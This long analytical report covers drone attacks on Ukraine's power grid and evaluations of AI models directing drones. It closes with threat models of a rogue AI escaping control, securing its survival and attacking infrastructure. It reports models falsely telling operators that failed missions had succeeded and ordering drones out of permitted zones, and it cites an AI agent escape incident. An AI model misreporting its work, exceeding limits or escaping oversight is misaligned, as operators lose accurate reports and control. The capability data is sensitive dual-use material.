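The IEA defines level 2 slightly differently, as concrete combined with electronic countermeasures. Against a silent drone, only the concrete would help.

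### How well the shelters held

The best-known result comes from Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research centre, in Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025). He said that by October 15, 2025, Russia had destroyed one autotransformer at the 74 facilities with level 2 protection, when a heavy missile hit it directly. He also described a site whose defences took 13 hits in one attack and kept working.

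The 74 "facilities" are probably individual transformers, since a parliamentary commission counted 69 sheltered transformers connected to the grid that month and five more awaiting connection. If so, a substation could lose other equipment, and even stop supplying power, and still count as a success. The 98 per cent figure is the share of all sheltered transformers that survived, including any whose shelters Russia never hit. The Restoration Agency says its shelters withstood strikes at more than 14 substations, so many of them were tested, but nobody has published the number of hits, which is needed to estimate the chance that a shelter survives an attack.

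The commission's report allows a more useful comparison, between sites with finished and unfinished level 2 shelters. In the second half of 2024, missiles and drones destroyed several transformers at sites where the shelters were unfinished. This evidence is rough, since one group may have been attacked more heavily than the other, but it supports the same conclusion as Kharchenko's figure.

Denys Shmyhal, then energy minister, told parliament that some shelters had survived up to 20 drone hits, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. Shmyhal had been prime minister while the government was building the shelters, so he had a stake in their success. He did not say how many shelters took that many hits, or how many failed sooner. The IEA makes a more modest claim, that levels 1 and 2 each reduce damage from indirect hits by about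 half. This is consistent with Kharchenko's claim, because a transformer can suffer some damage and survive.

Shmyhal also argued that concrete is cheaper than interception, because one Patriot missile costs about $3 million and stopping a ballistic missile can take several. At Ukrenergo's prices, a shelter costs about the same as one Patriot missile. The argument is much weaker for drones, because Ukraine could stop roughly 430 to 870 Shaheds with interceptor drones for the price of one shelter.

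Interceptors need a crew every night, even at a site that may never be attacked. Ten people at $100,000 a year would cost as much as the shelter in less than three years. A shelter needs no crew, although it protects only what is inside.

### Power plants and regional grids

The shelter results don't apply to most power plants, because nobody can enclose a whole plant. Serhii Sukhomlyn, head of the Restoration Agency, said that protecting a large thermal plant would take about five years and a structure like the one over the ruined Chornobyl reactor, which he called "absolutely unrealistic". Companies therefore shelter individual parts of their plants and rely on repairs for the rest. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, spent almost $240 million restoring its thermal plants between 2022 and 2024.

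On November 3, 2026, Russia launched 289 drones and 76 missiles at Ukraine, stopping generation at three DTEK plants. *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack* (Culverwell, 2026) describes it as the year's largest attack on energy sites.

Regional distribution companies had even less protection. Kharchenko said only a few of their facilities had shelters and most of the companies kept very few spares. The regulator had not allowed for shelters in the prices the companies could charge, and Kharchenko claimed that a director who built one anyway would go to prison. Like American site owners, the companies lacked the authority to protect their sites, but in their case this stopped them from building walls. In October 2025 the government set aside about $124 million to protect more than 100 of these smaller facilities, with most contracts at around $1.5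 million per facility.

### Unfinished work and the end of level 3

Ukraine's state auditors examined the Restoration Agency's part of the programme. At the end of 2024, its drone shelters were less than 75 per cent ready and its missile shelters less than 25 per cent, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Protection of Ukraine's energy facilities is incomplete* (2025). The agency had received almost 30 billion hryvnias over two years and spent 18.7 billion, so money was not the only problem. The auditors found that it had no experience of protecting energy sites, awarded contracts without open bidding and overstated some costs. The parliamentary commission later judged that the agency paid three to four times the market price, while Ukrenergo paid roughly the going rate.

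Ukrenergo's shelters were late too. The company blamed a long negotiation with the emergency service, which agreed to a single list of requirements only in August 2024. It also said that new military data had forced it to change its designs.

Level 3 went much worse. Work at most sites stopped in summer 2024 because, the government said, foreign partners saw no point in financing so many expensive structures before anyone had tested the design. A year later the Restoration Agency had completed none of the shelters, which were between 10 and 56 per cent ready. By its own figures, the agency spent at least 16 billion hryvnias, about $380 million, on level 3. At Ukrenergo's average price, that would have paid for about 130 level 2 shelters, nearly three times the 45 still under construction in October 2025.

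Some of the later work has also gone badly. Дуніна (2026), citing an opposition member of parliament, reported in *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* that contractors in the Kyiv region had received 750 million hryvnias (about $17 million) in advances for 26 protective structures and had finished none of them by November 2026. Official reports put the structures at 55 per cent ready on average, but the paperwork for completed work covered only 15 per cent of the cost. The General Staff judged that some of the designs did not account for drone strikes.

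Corruption may also have delayed the protection of nuclear plants' substations. Anti-corruption investigators released recordings in which they allege that insiders discussed taking 10 to 15 per cent of the value of such contracts. Even if concrete is a sound material, these problems make hardening less simple than it sounds, because a half-built shelter may protect very little.

### The 2026 strikes and the move underground

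Ukrenergo finished moving its first substation underground in 2026 and started on a second, each costing tens of millions of dollars, according to *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026). Vitalii Zaichenko, the company's head, said that moving more would take years. Aris also reports that Ukrenergo needs about $100 million to shelter roughly 100 key substations. That is about $1 million each, which is too little to bury them.

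Published figures for how much of the grid is protected differ. Aris writes that concrete covered more than half of Ukrenergo's transformers by the end of 2025. In November 2026 Serhii Nahorniak, a member of parliament's energy committee, said the share was only a third, as quoted in the Ukrainian-language *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах*. Aris and Nahorniak may be counting different things. Nahorniak says Ukrenergo has 84 substations with at least two large transformers each, or at least 168 in total. The 74 transformers that had shelters in October 2025 would be at most 44 per cent of that total, but 62 per cent of the 119 for which shelters were finished or under construction.

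By autumn 2026 Ukraine's largest transformers were fairly well protected, so Russia switched to attacking the smaller equipment around them, which is also slow to replace (Katola, 2026, *Russia changes tactics against Ukraine's grid to drag out repairs*). The shift is good evidence that the shelters work, since an attacker has little reason to avoid a shelter that fails. But customers lose power whichever part of a substation breaks.

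Ivan Yuryk, a Ukrenergo board member, said that repair crews could still fix much of the damage from missiles and drones within two or three hours if no second strike followed. Damage spread over a wide area took far longer to repair, according to *Росія змінила тактику ударів по електропідстанціях* (Журавльов, 2026).

Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter*, reported that repeated attacks were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairs. By late November, Ukraine's energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 strikes since September, and most regions had scheduled power cuts. Oleksandr Danylyuk, an associate fellow at RUSI, said in ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) that the attacks were overwhelming Ukraine's ability to repair the damage.

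Hryhorii Plachkov, a former head of Ukraine's nuclear regulator, doubts that even concrete would survive daily hits for long. In NV's *Russia aims to cut consumers off from nuclear plants by striking substations* (2026), he calls for more air defence around the grid as well as more shelters. The IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) also describes air defence as still the best way to protect critical infrastructure. Shelters and repair crews need something to limit how often the attacker can strike again.

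### What a country at peace could copy

The IEA reports that Russia attacked Ukraine's energy system 4,500 times in 2025, using about 50,000 drones and 1,800 missiles. A saboteur in a country at peace would probably have a few small drones and would find it hard to attack again the next night. Repeated strikes, Ukraine's biggest difficulty, would therefore be much rarer, and modest protection would be more effective.

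#### Nets and walls

The IEA recommends fences, barriers and cameras at all energy sites, with stronger protection where the threat justifies it. Companies can also store sandbags and barriers to put up during a crisis. The strongest protection is best reserved for new substations. Estonia, however, began shielding parts of its existing grid with concrete in March 2026, after a drone hit a power plant.

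Even simple shelters become expensive in large numbers. If E.ON spent $1.5 million on each of its 2,720 substations, the amount Ukraine spends on small ones, the total would be about $4 billion, and German construction costs are higher. Protecting a short list of vital transformers is much more realistic. The first $250 million in American World Cup grants would have bought nearly 90 level 2 shelters at Ukrenergo's average price. American builders would charge more, but the shelters would remain in use after the tournament.

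#### Spare transformers

Spare equipment matters because replacements are slow to arrive. Aris says a transformer takes months to replace, and Yuryk said that few companies in the world make high-voltage equipment, so Ukrenergo waits a long time for its orders. The company has received more than €1 billion in donations since 2022 and invests its foreign aid mainly in emergency stocks. It keeps whole autotransformers ready to install.

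A country at peace could do this more cheaply by choosing standard designs, so that one spare fits many substations. The IEA also suggests agreements with manufacturers for priority in an emergency, and it advised Ukraine to keep some of its stock in neighbouring countries so that an attacker could not reach all of it. A country also needs people to install the spares. Ukraine's companies benefited from having their own engineers, while many utilities elsewhere have outsourced maintenance.

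A spare transformer may be the best purchase for a utility that does not know which site will be attacked. A shelter protects one transformer, but a spare can replace any compatible one, including one lost to a storm or an ordinary fault.

#### Redundancy

A grid with several routes to each city can lose a substation without causing a blackout. Ukraine inherited plenty of generating capacity and a well-connected grid from the Soviet Union, but some single failures could still cut power to large areas. Nahorniak said in November that the country could generate plenty of electricity but had trouble delivering it. Extra power plants would have solved that problem only if they were close to the people who needed the electricity.

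Batteries and small generators can supply power during blackouts. In 2025 DTEK and the American company Fluence installed batteries at six sites, which together can supply 600,000 homes for two hours. The project cost €125 million and took years to plan and six months to build. A hospital in Zhytomyr uses solar panels and batteries to run its intensive care unit and surgical department for several hours during a blackout.

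Such projects take time, even in a country that badly needs them. *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026) reported that Ukraine's regional resilience plans were only 47 per cent complete at the start of September.

#### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plants already have some of the strongest passive protection of any civilian site. A modern reactor normally sits inside a containment building, a thick concrete and steel shell that should keep radiation in after an accident. The shell also makes the reactor a very difficult target for a small drone, which is consistent with the American regulator's 2019 decision not to require defences against commercial drones.

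A nuclear reactor's containment structure protects people from radiation. The electricity still reaches them through ordinary substations and power lines outside that structure, so a nuclear plant needs the same shelters and spare parts as the rest of the grid.

### Where hardening cannot help

| Site | What walls, nets or concrete can protect | What spares and back-ups can do | What remains exposed |
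|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | Transformers and control equipment | Restore supply in hours or days if the parts are in stock | Equipment too spread out to cover |
| Thermal power plant | Selected parts | Replace some of the lost output | Most of the plant |
| Nuclear plant | The reactor, through its containment | Keep safety systems running | The link to customers |
| Airport | Buildings, and aircraft inside strong hangars | Restore power, radar and radio | Runways in use and aircraft in the air |
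| Stadium | People under a solid roof, to some extent | Keep lights and communications working | A crowd in open stands |
| City | Essential services, and people who reach a shelter | Keep heat, water and hospitals going | Most homes and anyone outdoors |

Spare parts and repairs do not protect crowds. A stadium could put up nets or a roof, but there is no published evidence that either would protect spectators from a determined attack.

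Shelters are less useful at airports. A strong hangar might have protected the parked cargo aircraft at Leipzig, but airliners have to come out to load, take off and land. Most closures caused by drones also involve no damage, and shelters would not let managers reopen a runway while a drone was flying over it.

People in cities can take shelter if they have enough warning. In September 2026 Kyiv introduced separate alerts for Shaheds and missiles, and most businesses now stay open during Shahed alerts. *The winter war* (Popova, 2026) reports that schools must still stop lessons above ground, and that those without underground classrooms have moved online. Sheltering works fairly well against a Shahed that radar has followed for an hour, but an FPV drone launched from a few kilometres away could arrive before most people had reached the stairs.

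Birnbaum's advice to prepare for successful attacks is therefore sound for E.ON and most grid companies. At airports and stadiums, following it would protect the buildings but leave most of the people unprotected. These sites still need a way to stop drones or keep them from taking off.

Passive protection works the same way whether a person or an AI directs the drone. But Russian planners noticed which equipment had shelters and attacked the rest, and a capable AI planner could presumably do the same.

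## How well AI systems can direct drones

AI models are good at desk work such as working out which substations have no shelter. Flying a drone to one takes other skills, which several research groups measured in 2026. The best general models could send a drone to a fixed place, write software that made it follow a person, and coordinate four drones in a simulator. But they were slow and got lost easily, and in real flights the largest models rarely kept up with anything that moved. The programs that guide attack drones in Ukraine are much smaller and do far less, but they react quickly and need no radio link while they work.

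### Project Pilot

In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, AI models had to make a small quadcopter find a particular person in an office and follow them. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs designed and ran the test. Working from videos of the office and a photo of the person's face, the models wrote programs to steer the drone rather than steering it themselves.

Andon Labs split the job into five parts. The software had to build a map of the office from video, work out where the drone was on that map, fly from room to room, recognise the person, and keep the person in view at a steady distance. Andon's staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, first solved all five parts with the help of AI coding tools. A model passed a part if its program did at least as well as the staff's solution.

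The team tested 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, over ten simulated runs. Newer models generally got further on every part. Fable 5 did best, passing four of the five parts in its best runs but only three on average. No model passed the map-building part, where the best result was about 47 per cent of the standard. Anthropic estimates that models can do a task consistently about six months after they can first do it once.

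Fable 5's software then flew the real drone and followed a person more closely than Andon's own program had. But errors in the map made the navigation inaccurate, and the drone hit a wall where the software had wrongly located a doorway, so it never completed the whole mission.

Anthropic expects the full mission to become possible soon after a model can build the map. This is a reasonable inference because the other parts already work, but they have worked only at low speed in one office with few people around, and nobody tried them outdoors or in a crowd. A drone with satellite navigation would not need a map built by the model to cross open ground, so the failure to build one is not very reassuring for outdoor sites.

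The equipment can be inexpensive. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes a consumer drone that followed someone around a house using software written by widely available AI models.

In the LessWrong discussion *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, one reader thought the five-part plan was too rigid and suggested that a model could look around and move as it went. Andon Labs replied that it had tried having models order one small movement at a time, but the drone was far too slow to follow anyone and the models were "really bad at this".

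### Writing the controls and working them

Anthropic's tests with ground robots found the same split between writing software and steering. In August 2025 the company asked two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the exercise with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands.

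Opus 4.7 took less than ten minutes, on average over three trials, to do the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had needed about three hours and the other team six. Less than a year earlier, the best Claude model could not even connect to the robot dog by itself. Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. Its program got the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly towards home, but could not control the ball's path. People steering the dog by hand had managed this with some practice.

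*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) investigated why by giving models several ways to control a robot, from setting the force in each motor to giving simple orders to a ready-made walking program. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude versions from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview.

Keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 decisions a second. The models made one every few seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers paused the simulation between decisions to give the models enough time, but the models still mostly failed when they controlled the movements directly. The best model completed 5.5 per cent of its tasks with a robot arm in a simulated kitchen.

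The models did much better when a ready-made controller handled the walking and they only had to tell the robot where to go. Mythos Preview scored highest, with 54 out of 100 on a set of navigation tasks. Most of the remaining mistakes were about location. No model completed one loop of an office corridor with a real robot dog. Some did not notice the turn, and others turned twice. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and ran the robot at the glass until someone stopped it.

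Drones are easier to direct than these results might suggest, because nearly every drone has an autopilot that keeps it level and corrects for wind many times a second. An AI model only has to decide where the drone should go next, which is the part that models do better.

### Steering by camera

Two studies from 2026 tested models that steered drones one decision at a time, using the picture from the drone's camera. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 30 simulated missions, with each mission run three times. Typical instructions were to read a car's licence plate, take a closer look at a burning ship and follow the main road.

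Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most missions of any model, 34.8 per cent. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.6 was close behind, and Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download, completed 26.7 per cent. Most of the other models completed less than 10 per cent. Three people flying with a keyboard completed 84.4 per cent, and two people limited, like the models, to still pictures and typed commands completed 70 per cent. The clumsy interface therefore explains some of the gap between people and models, but probably not most of it.

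Some models reported success after a few steps while still far from the target. Others circled a landmark until they ran out of moves, or arrived but misidentified what was there, such as labeling a rhinoceros an elephant. How well a model interpreted a single image predicted its results only moderately well. The task also required keeping track of past actions and changing approach when they were not working.

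The second study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, describes a test called DroneCATS, which Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) built at the South Korean company NAVER. At each step the model could fly towards a point in the picture, turn, stop to think, or declare that it had arrived. Ten models made 160 simulated runs each, and five of them made 20 real flights each with a small DJI Tello quadcopter.

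| Model | Time per decision | Simulated runs completed | Real flights to a still target | Real flights to a moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 s | 64% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 s | 46% | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4 s | 21% | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, as released | 0.6 s | 0% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, trained for drones | 0.6 s | 31% | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

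Gemini 3.7 Flash was nearly perfect against stationary targets but lost every moving one. In the simulator, the moving targets travelled at no more than 0.3 metres a second, about a fifth of walking pace, and the large models often kept up. In real flight, the radio links added a delay, and the large models could no longer keep up. Only a very small model that the researchers had trained to fly drones did better in reality than in simulation. It was less capable in general but made each decision in about a sixth of the time. The exact ranking may not hold, since each entry had only ten flights, but the effect of delay also appeared in simulation.

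The scores may understate how often a drone reaches its target. A run counted as a success only if the model declared its arrival, and small models often reached the target and flew on without declaring it. These failures should not reassure a defender much, because the drone still reached its target. Qwen3.5-9B came close enough in 63 per cent of simulated runs but was scored as successful in only 21 per cent.

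DroneCATS is probably an easier test than the one in the earlier study. Qwen3.5-27B, which was tested in both, completed 10 per cent of the missions in the earlier study and 39 per cent of the runs in DroneCATS. Gemini's 64 per cent in DroneCATS therefore does not mean that models had nearly doubled their ability between the two.

The models tested also differ in age. Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested nothing newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DroneCATS included the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, but its OpenAI model was the older GPT-5. These tests and Project Pilot do not cover the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026. Those models may well do better, since scores have risen steadily, but nobody has published results for them.

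### Giving orders to an autopilot

Models look far more competent when they do not have to interpret images. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) connected 22 models to the two most widely used open-source autopilots. Each model received requests in plain English and responded with commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point". The autopilot flew the drone and reported its position.

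The researchers scored 1,037 trials, all but 27 of them simulated. Of the 11 models they tested most thoroughly, eight completed at least 90 per cent of the routine missions on one autopilot and seven did so on the other. Of the 27 trials with real drones, 25 succeeded, but the drones flew inside netted cages at no more than two metres a second. A less routine mission required a model to look up the nearest hospital on a map service, fly there and come back, and the models succeeded in 37 of 51 trials.

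When asked to hover for about ten seconds, the models came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials, because they have no clock and could only estimate how long their own replies took. The models also falsely reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded in 62 of the 124 failed trials. In one of these, the drone was more than a kilometre from where it had taken off.

An ordinary script without AI flew the fixed missions faster than the models and with exact timing. Because a power plant stays in one place, AI adds little to the task of sending a drone there, which is old and simple. Models are more useful when the instructions are vague, the destination is not known in advance or something goes wrong on the way. Several models recovered without help after the system refused a command.

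Ramos Silva and Burke assumed the model's commands could not be trusted and checked each one in separate software. In 62 trials a model ordered the drone out of its permitted zone, and the software blocked the order each time. In a similar system without this boundary, the drone left the zone in nine of 30 trials. Such limits are a good safeguard for a company that runs drones legally, but they don't protect against an operator who leaves them out.

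### Several drones at once

DroneCATS also tested whether one model could manage four drones in a simulator. The tasks required several drones to split up, for example to search four corridors for the right sign. In the hardest task, the drones had to find and read three numbers, and then one drone had to enter the corridor marked with the sum of the numbers.

Park and colleagues tried two arrangements. In the first, one model used all four cameras and steered every drone. In the second, the model gave written orders to four other models, each of which flew one drone. They ran each arrangement 30 times per model.

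Gemini 3.7 Flash completed half of the missions when it steered all four drones and 93 per cent when it acted as a commander. Claude Opus 5 improved from 47 to 87 per cent with the same change. Large models steering alone were too slow because they needed about seven seconds to move all four drones one step. The group therefore moved about eight times a minute, compared with 29 times under a commander. On the hardest task, Gemini and Opus each succeeded in eight of ten runs as commanders, and no other commander succeeded in more than four.

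With two real drones, Gemini completed the hardest task in five of six flights, Opus in three and a smaller model in one. The team could not fly more than two at once because the drones' Wi-Fi signals interfered with each other.

These results are impressive for models not trained to command drones, but directing four slow drones in a simulator is far simpler than attacking a defended city. Mass attacks do not require this ability, since Russia and Iran have launched hundreds of drones in a day with people planning the routes. An AI commander could add the ability to change the plan in flight, but DroneCATS tested this only on a puzzle, with no one trying to stop the drones.

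Armed forces are interested in the same arrangement. Early in 2026 Anthropic competed unsuccessfully in a Pentagon contest worth $100 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*. The company's proposal was to have Claude turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a fleet of drones. Claude would not have chosen targets, and people could have shut the system down.

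### A large model far away or a small program on board

The most capable models run in data centres. A drone that depends on one has to send pictures or position reports over a data link and wait for an answer. If jamming or bad reception breaks the link, the drone does whatever its autopilot does by default.

Waiting also takes time, and a fast drone covers a lot of ground between decisions:

distance flown between decisions = speed × time per decision

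If a model takes 3.5 seconds per decision, a consumer quadcopter at its top speed of 87 km/h would fly about 85 metres between instructions, and an FPV drone at 160 km/h would fly about 155 metres. At 0.6 seconds per decision, the distances fall to about 15 and 27 metres. A remote model can therefore choose a route or a destination, but it could not guide a fast drone through its last few seconds of flight.

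A small program on the drone avoids both problems. It has no data link to lose, and it can react many times a second if it has only one thing to do, such as keeping an object in the centre of the picture. But it can do little else. The small Cosmos model that flew well in DroneCATS succeeded in only one of 30 missions as a commander. Three small models that Ramos Silva and Burke ran on a laptop on the ground failed most of their missions.

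Small models are improving, and Park and colleagues estimate that one of Cosmos's size would fit in the memory of a computer that a drone can carry. They did not fly it that way, however. The real flights in DroneCATS and those by Ramos Silva and Burke all used a Wi-Fi link between the drone and a computer on the ground, so none of them shows a general AI model flying a drone without a radio link.

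But a large model can do its work before the flight, without staying in contact with the drone. It can plan the mission or write the software, as the models did in Project Pilot, and leave a simpler program to carry out the mission. Ramos Silva and Burke demonstrated a limited version of this without any AI model. A script started a 38-minute simulated survey flight and then lost its connection for four minutes, but the flight continued because other software held the plan. A capable AI model may therefore be behind an attack even if the drone has no data link, though the model cannot change the plan until it regains contact.

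### Skills with military uses

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more alarming set of tests in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*. The tests measured how well AI models could find people from scraps of information and write flight software for simulated weapons. The main models were Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

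The best models located outdoor photographs more accurately than the top players of an online geography game, although the models and the players were tested on different pictures. The models could also link one person's accounts on several social networks, and they took minutes to process material that an analyst would need hours just to read. These abilities threaten individuals more than infrastructure, because the locations of power plants are not secret.

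In the flight tests, each model wrote software for a simulated quadcopter and revised it based on how it performed. The best models' software worked most of the time in the easiest settings. It did worse when the target moved, and in the hardest settings almost every attempt failed. Interference with satellite navigation made nearly all the programs much less accurate, which suggests this older countermeasure still has some use. Kimi K3 trailed the best Claude models, often by a wide margin, but could do some of the simpler tasks.

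The tests were run in simulation with simplified images, so the scores are not hit rates for real weapons. Anthropic considers the scores a lower bound on what the models can do, because the models had no internet access and no human partner to correct their mistakes. Anthropic also reports that it has caught people using Claude for this kind of work and has added filters to block them. Such filters do not protect against models that people run on their own computers.

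Anthropic draws policy conclusions from these tests, including support for limits on the computing power available to China, so it would help if outsiders repeated the tests. But the company had little to gain by showing that its own products were the most capable at weapons work. The ranking is also plausible, since models that are better at programming in general did better on these tests.

### Onboard guidance in war

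The onboard autonomy that Ukrainian forces use is more limited than much of the publicity about it implies. According to Anthropic, the operator of a current Ukrainian FPV drone picks the target and locks on to it, and the drone's computer then flies the last few hundred metres. The computer takes over because the video link often fails near the target and the final approach is too fast for many pilots.

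Because of this narrow ability, jamming the link during the final approach no longer saves the target. Jamming can still work earlier, while the pilot is searching for something to attack, unless the drone is controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

The Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently selected its own target at the end of its flight. The attack is evidence that such drones can kill and that they make mistakes in built-up areas.

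Weapons that armies call autonomous usually keep a person involved, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (2026). The combat drones that General Atomics and Anduril are building for the US Air Force are meant to find, track and attack targets, but a person decides whether to fire or abort. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told the Bulletin that full autonomy in Ukraine is "not really that reliable" and that armies don't use it very often. Her remark is more convincing because she is vice chair of a group that campaigns against such weapons and has no obvious reason to play down their spread.

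The Bulletin mentions a Ukrainian general who wrote on LinkedIn that Russia had turned the Shahed into a weapon that sees, decides and strikes without outside commands. The article doesn't give evidence of how often such a drone has found a target by itself or picked the wrong one, so it is impossible to say how well the system works.

People still do most of the work involved in an attack. They decide its purpose, choose the area, prepare the drone, bring it within range and launch it. They also judge whether a target is worth hitting and call off a mistaken attack while they still have a link to the drone. As Choussat argued, however, an attacker who does not care who dies needs much less of that judgement.

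The physical work may be the hardest part to hand over to an AI system. Matt Smith, the reporter who wrote the Bulletin article, spent months trying to build an autonomous drone with advice from popular chatbots. The software for recognising and tracking an object took a day. But he had to hire several experts to help build the aircraft, because the wiring diagrams were missing or wrong and the chatbots could not tell when a wire was in the wrong place. When the drone finally flew by itself in late July 2026, it followed its route and returned to within a few feet of its starting point, but crashed because the software had mishandled its height.

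Smith was a beginner, and a skilled builder would have done better with or without a chatbot. The robot dog was also much easier for Opus 4.7 to work with, since it was a finished product that needed only a cable and some code. Current models are therefore much more useful to someone who already has a working drone than to someone who has to build one from parts.

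## How existing defences would meet an attack by a rogue AI

Existing defences would probably stop one hijacked camera drone at a well-guarded stadium, but would probably fail at most sites if drones attacked many places at once. In cases between these two, the outcome depends less on who or what sent the drones than on whether they use a radio link and what is beneath them. These judgements are inferred from evidence about hobbyists, wars, equipment trials and crisis exercises.

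### What a rogue AI would gain and what it would still need

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as three separate threats to national security. They expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and they want to keep the most capable AI away from terrorists. Neither measure is aimed at an AI system that has already escaped its developers.

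The biggest difference between a rogue AI and a human attacker is that the AI might not be deterred by the threat of retaliation. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, points out that deterrence needs an opponent that can perceive a threat, weigh the cost and change its behaviour. An AI system that could copy itself and secure its own computing power might have little to lose from sanctions, lawsuits or even bombs. The paper accepts that such a system may be unlikely in the near term. The OpenAI agents that escaped and broke into Hugging Face the following summer fell far short of this, but their escape makes it slightly harder to assume that such a system is unlikely soon.

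In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) is more hopeful about deterrence. A rogue AI might hold back if it was unsure its plan would work, so sturdy infrastructure and credible plans for shutting the AI down could deter it even if punishment could not. This is plausible because it requires only that the AI cares about succeeding.

A rogue AI could also direct attacks on many sites at once. A human group has to recruit and train more people for every extra target, whereas software can be copied. But the AI would still need a drone within range of each site.

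A rogue AI could also adapt quickly, though mostly in software. AI models can already rewrite a control program in minutes, but the change that hurt Ukraine's defence most in 2026 was a new engine, which Russia had to manufacture.

A rogue AI's indifference to the law is a smaller advantage, since terrorists share it. The people and companies that the AI relied on would still risk prosecution.

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. It would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough to survive in one region. For a drone attack it would also need aircraft, charged batteries and usually somebody to carry them. Hijacking machines already in place would avoid part of that work. The Sociable quotes a warning in a working paper from RAND, an American research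 organisation, that general-purpose robots "might be one software update or hack away" from a robot insurgency. The same worry applies to internet-connected drones, but a hijacker can use only the machines near the target, with whatever they are carrying.

### Whether it would choose drones at all

A capable rogue AI might well prefer other methods to drones. Hendrycks and his co-authors focus mostly on engineered diseases and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and mention "next-generation drones" only in a list of weapons that might give a state an advantage. An AI system's most obvious strength is with computers. If it could break into a power plant's control system, it would not need a drone, a battery or a helper.

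RAND's research on human extinction, a much more extreme outcome than an attack on infrastructure, also focuses on other dangers. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND found AI could conceivably cause extinction, but only with extreme difficulty, and that pandemics were a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer made a similar case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

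Critics of that work think it underestimates the danger, but their argument gives even less reason to expect drone attacks. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI would take control first and then be in no hurry. An open attack on a stadium would warn everyone while people could still respond. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a post on an online forum, suggests that an early rogue AI might reasonably flee and try to secure its own survival. Attacking the power grid would then make little sense, since the AI would need electricity itself.

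These arguments depend on the AI planning well and having time. Gruetzemacher notes that a system that expects its developers to replace it soon might take large risks. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) add in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that AI systems far below superintelligence can, through disruption alone, cause people to lose control of things they care about. A crude system might use drones because it happened to have access to some. The arguments that a rogue AI would prefer other methods are therefore a good reason to spend more on cybersecurity than on defence specifically against AI-directed drones, but they do not rule out a drone attack.

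### Four attacks and the defence chain

The table gives the likely result of each step for four kinds of attack. A "prepared site" has equipment and trained officers like those at the World Cup, which very few places have on an ordinary day. The entries are judgements, because nobody has published a trial of any of these attacks against a civilian site.

| Step | One hijacked consumer drone | Several drones steered over a data link | One drone with onboard autonomy | A large launch at many sites |
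|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Likely at a prepared site | Likely if receivers recognise the link | Less likely, and later | Only at the few sites with sensors |
| Identify | Hard, because it looks like a hobbyist's drone | Easier, because several arrive together | Hard until a camera has a clear view | Easy once the first reports spread |
| Decide | Possible in time | Possible, but each drone adds work | Very little time if the drone is fast | Sites act alone or wait for orders |
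| Stop | Good chance, by takeover or jamming | Fair chance by jamming, poor if defenders must catch each drone | Only by force, unless it relies on satellites | Poor at most sites |

#### One hijacked consumer drone

If an AI system took control of someone else's camera drone and flew it towards a stadium, the drone would still have its usual radio link, so a prepared team would have a good chance of detecting it quickly. In tests, DHS's radio receiver usually detected drones quickly.

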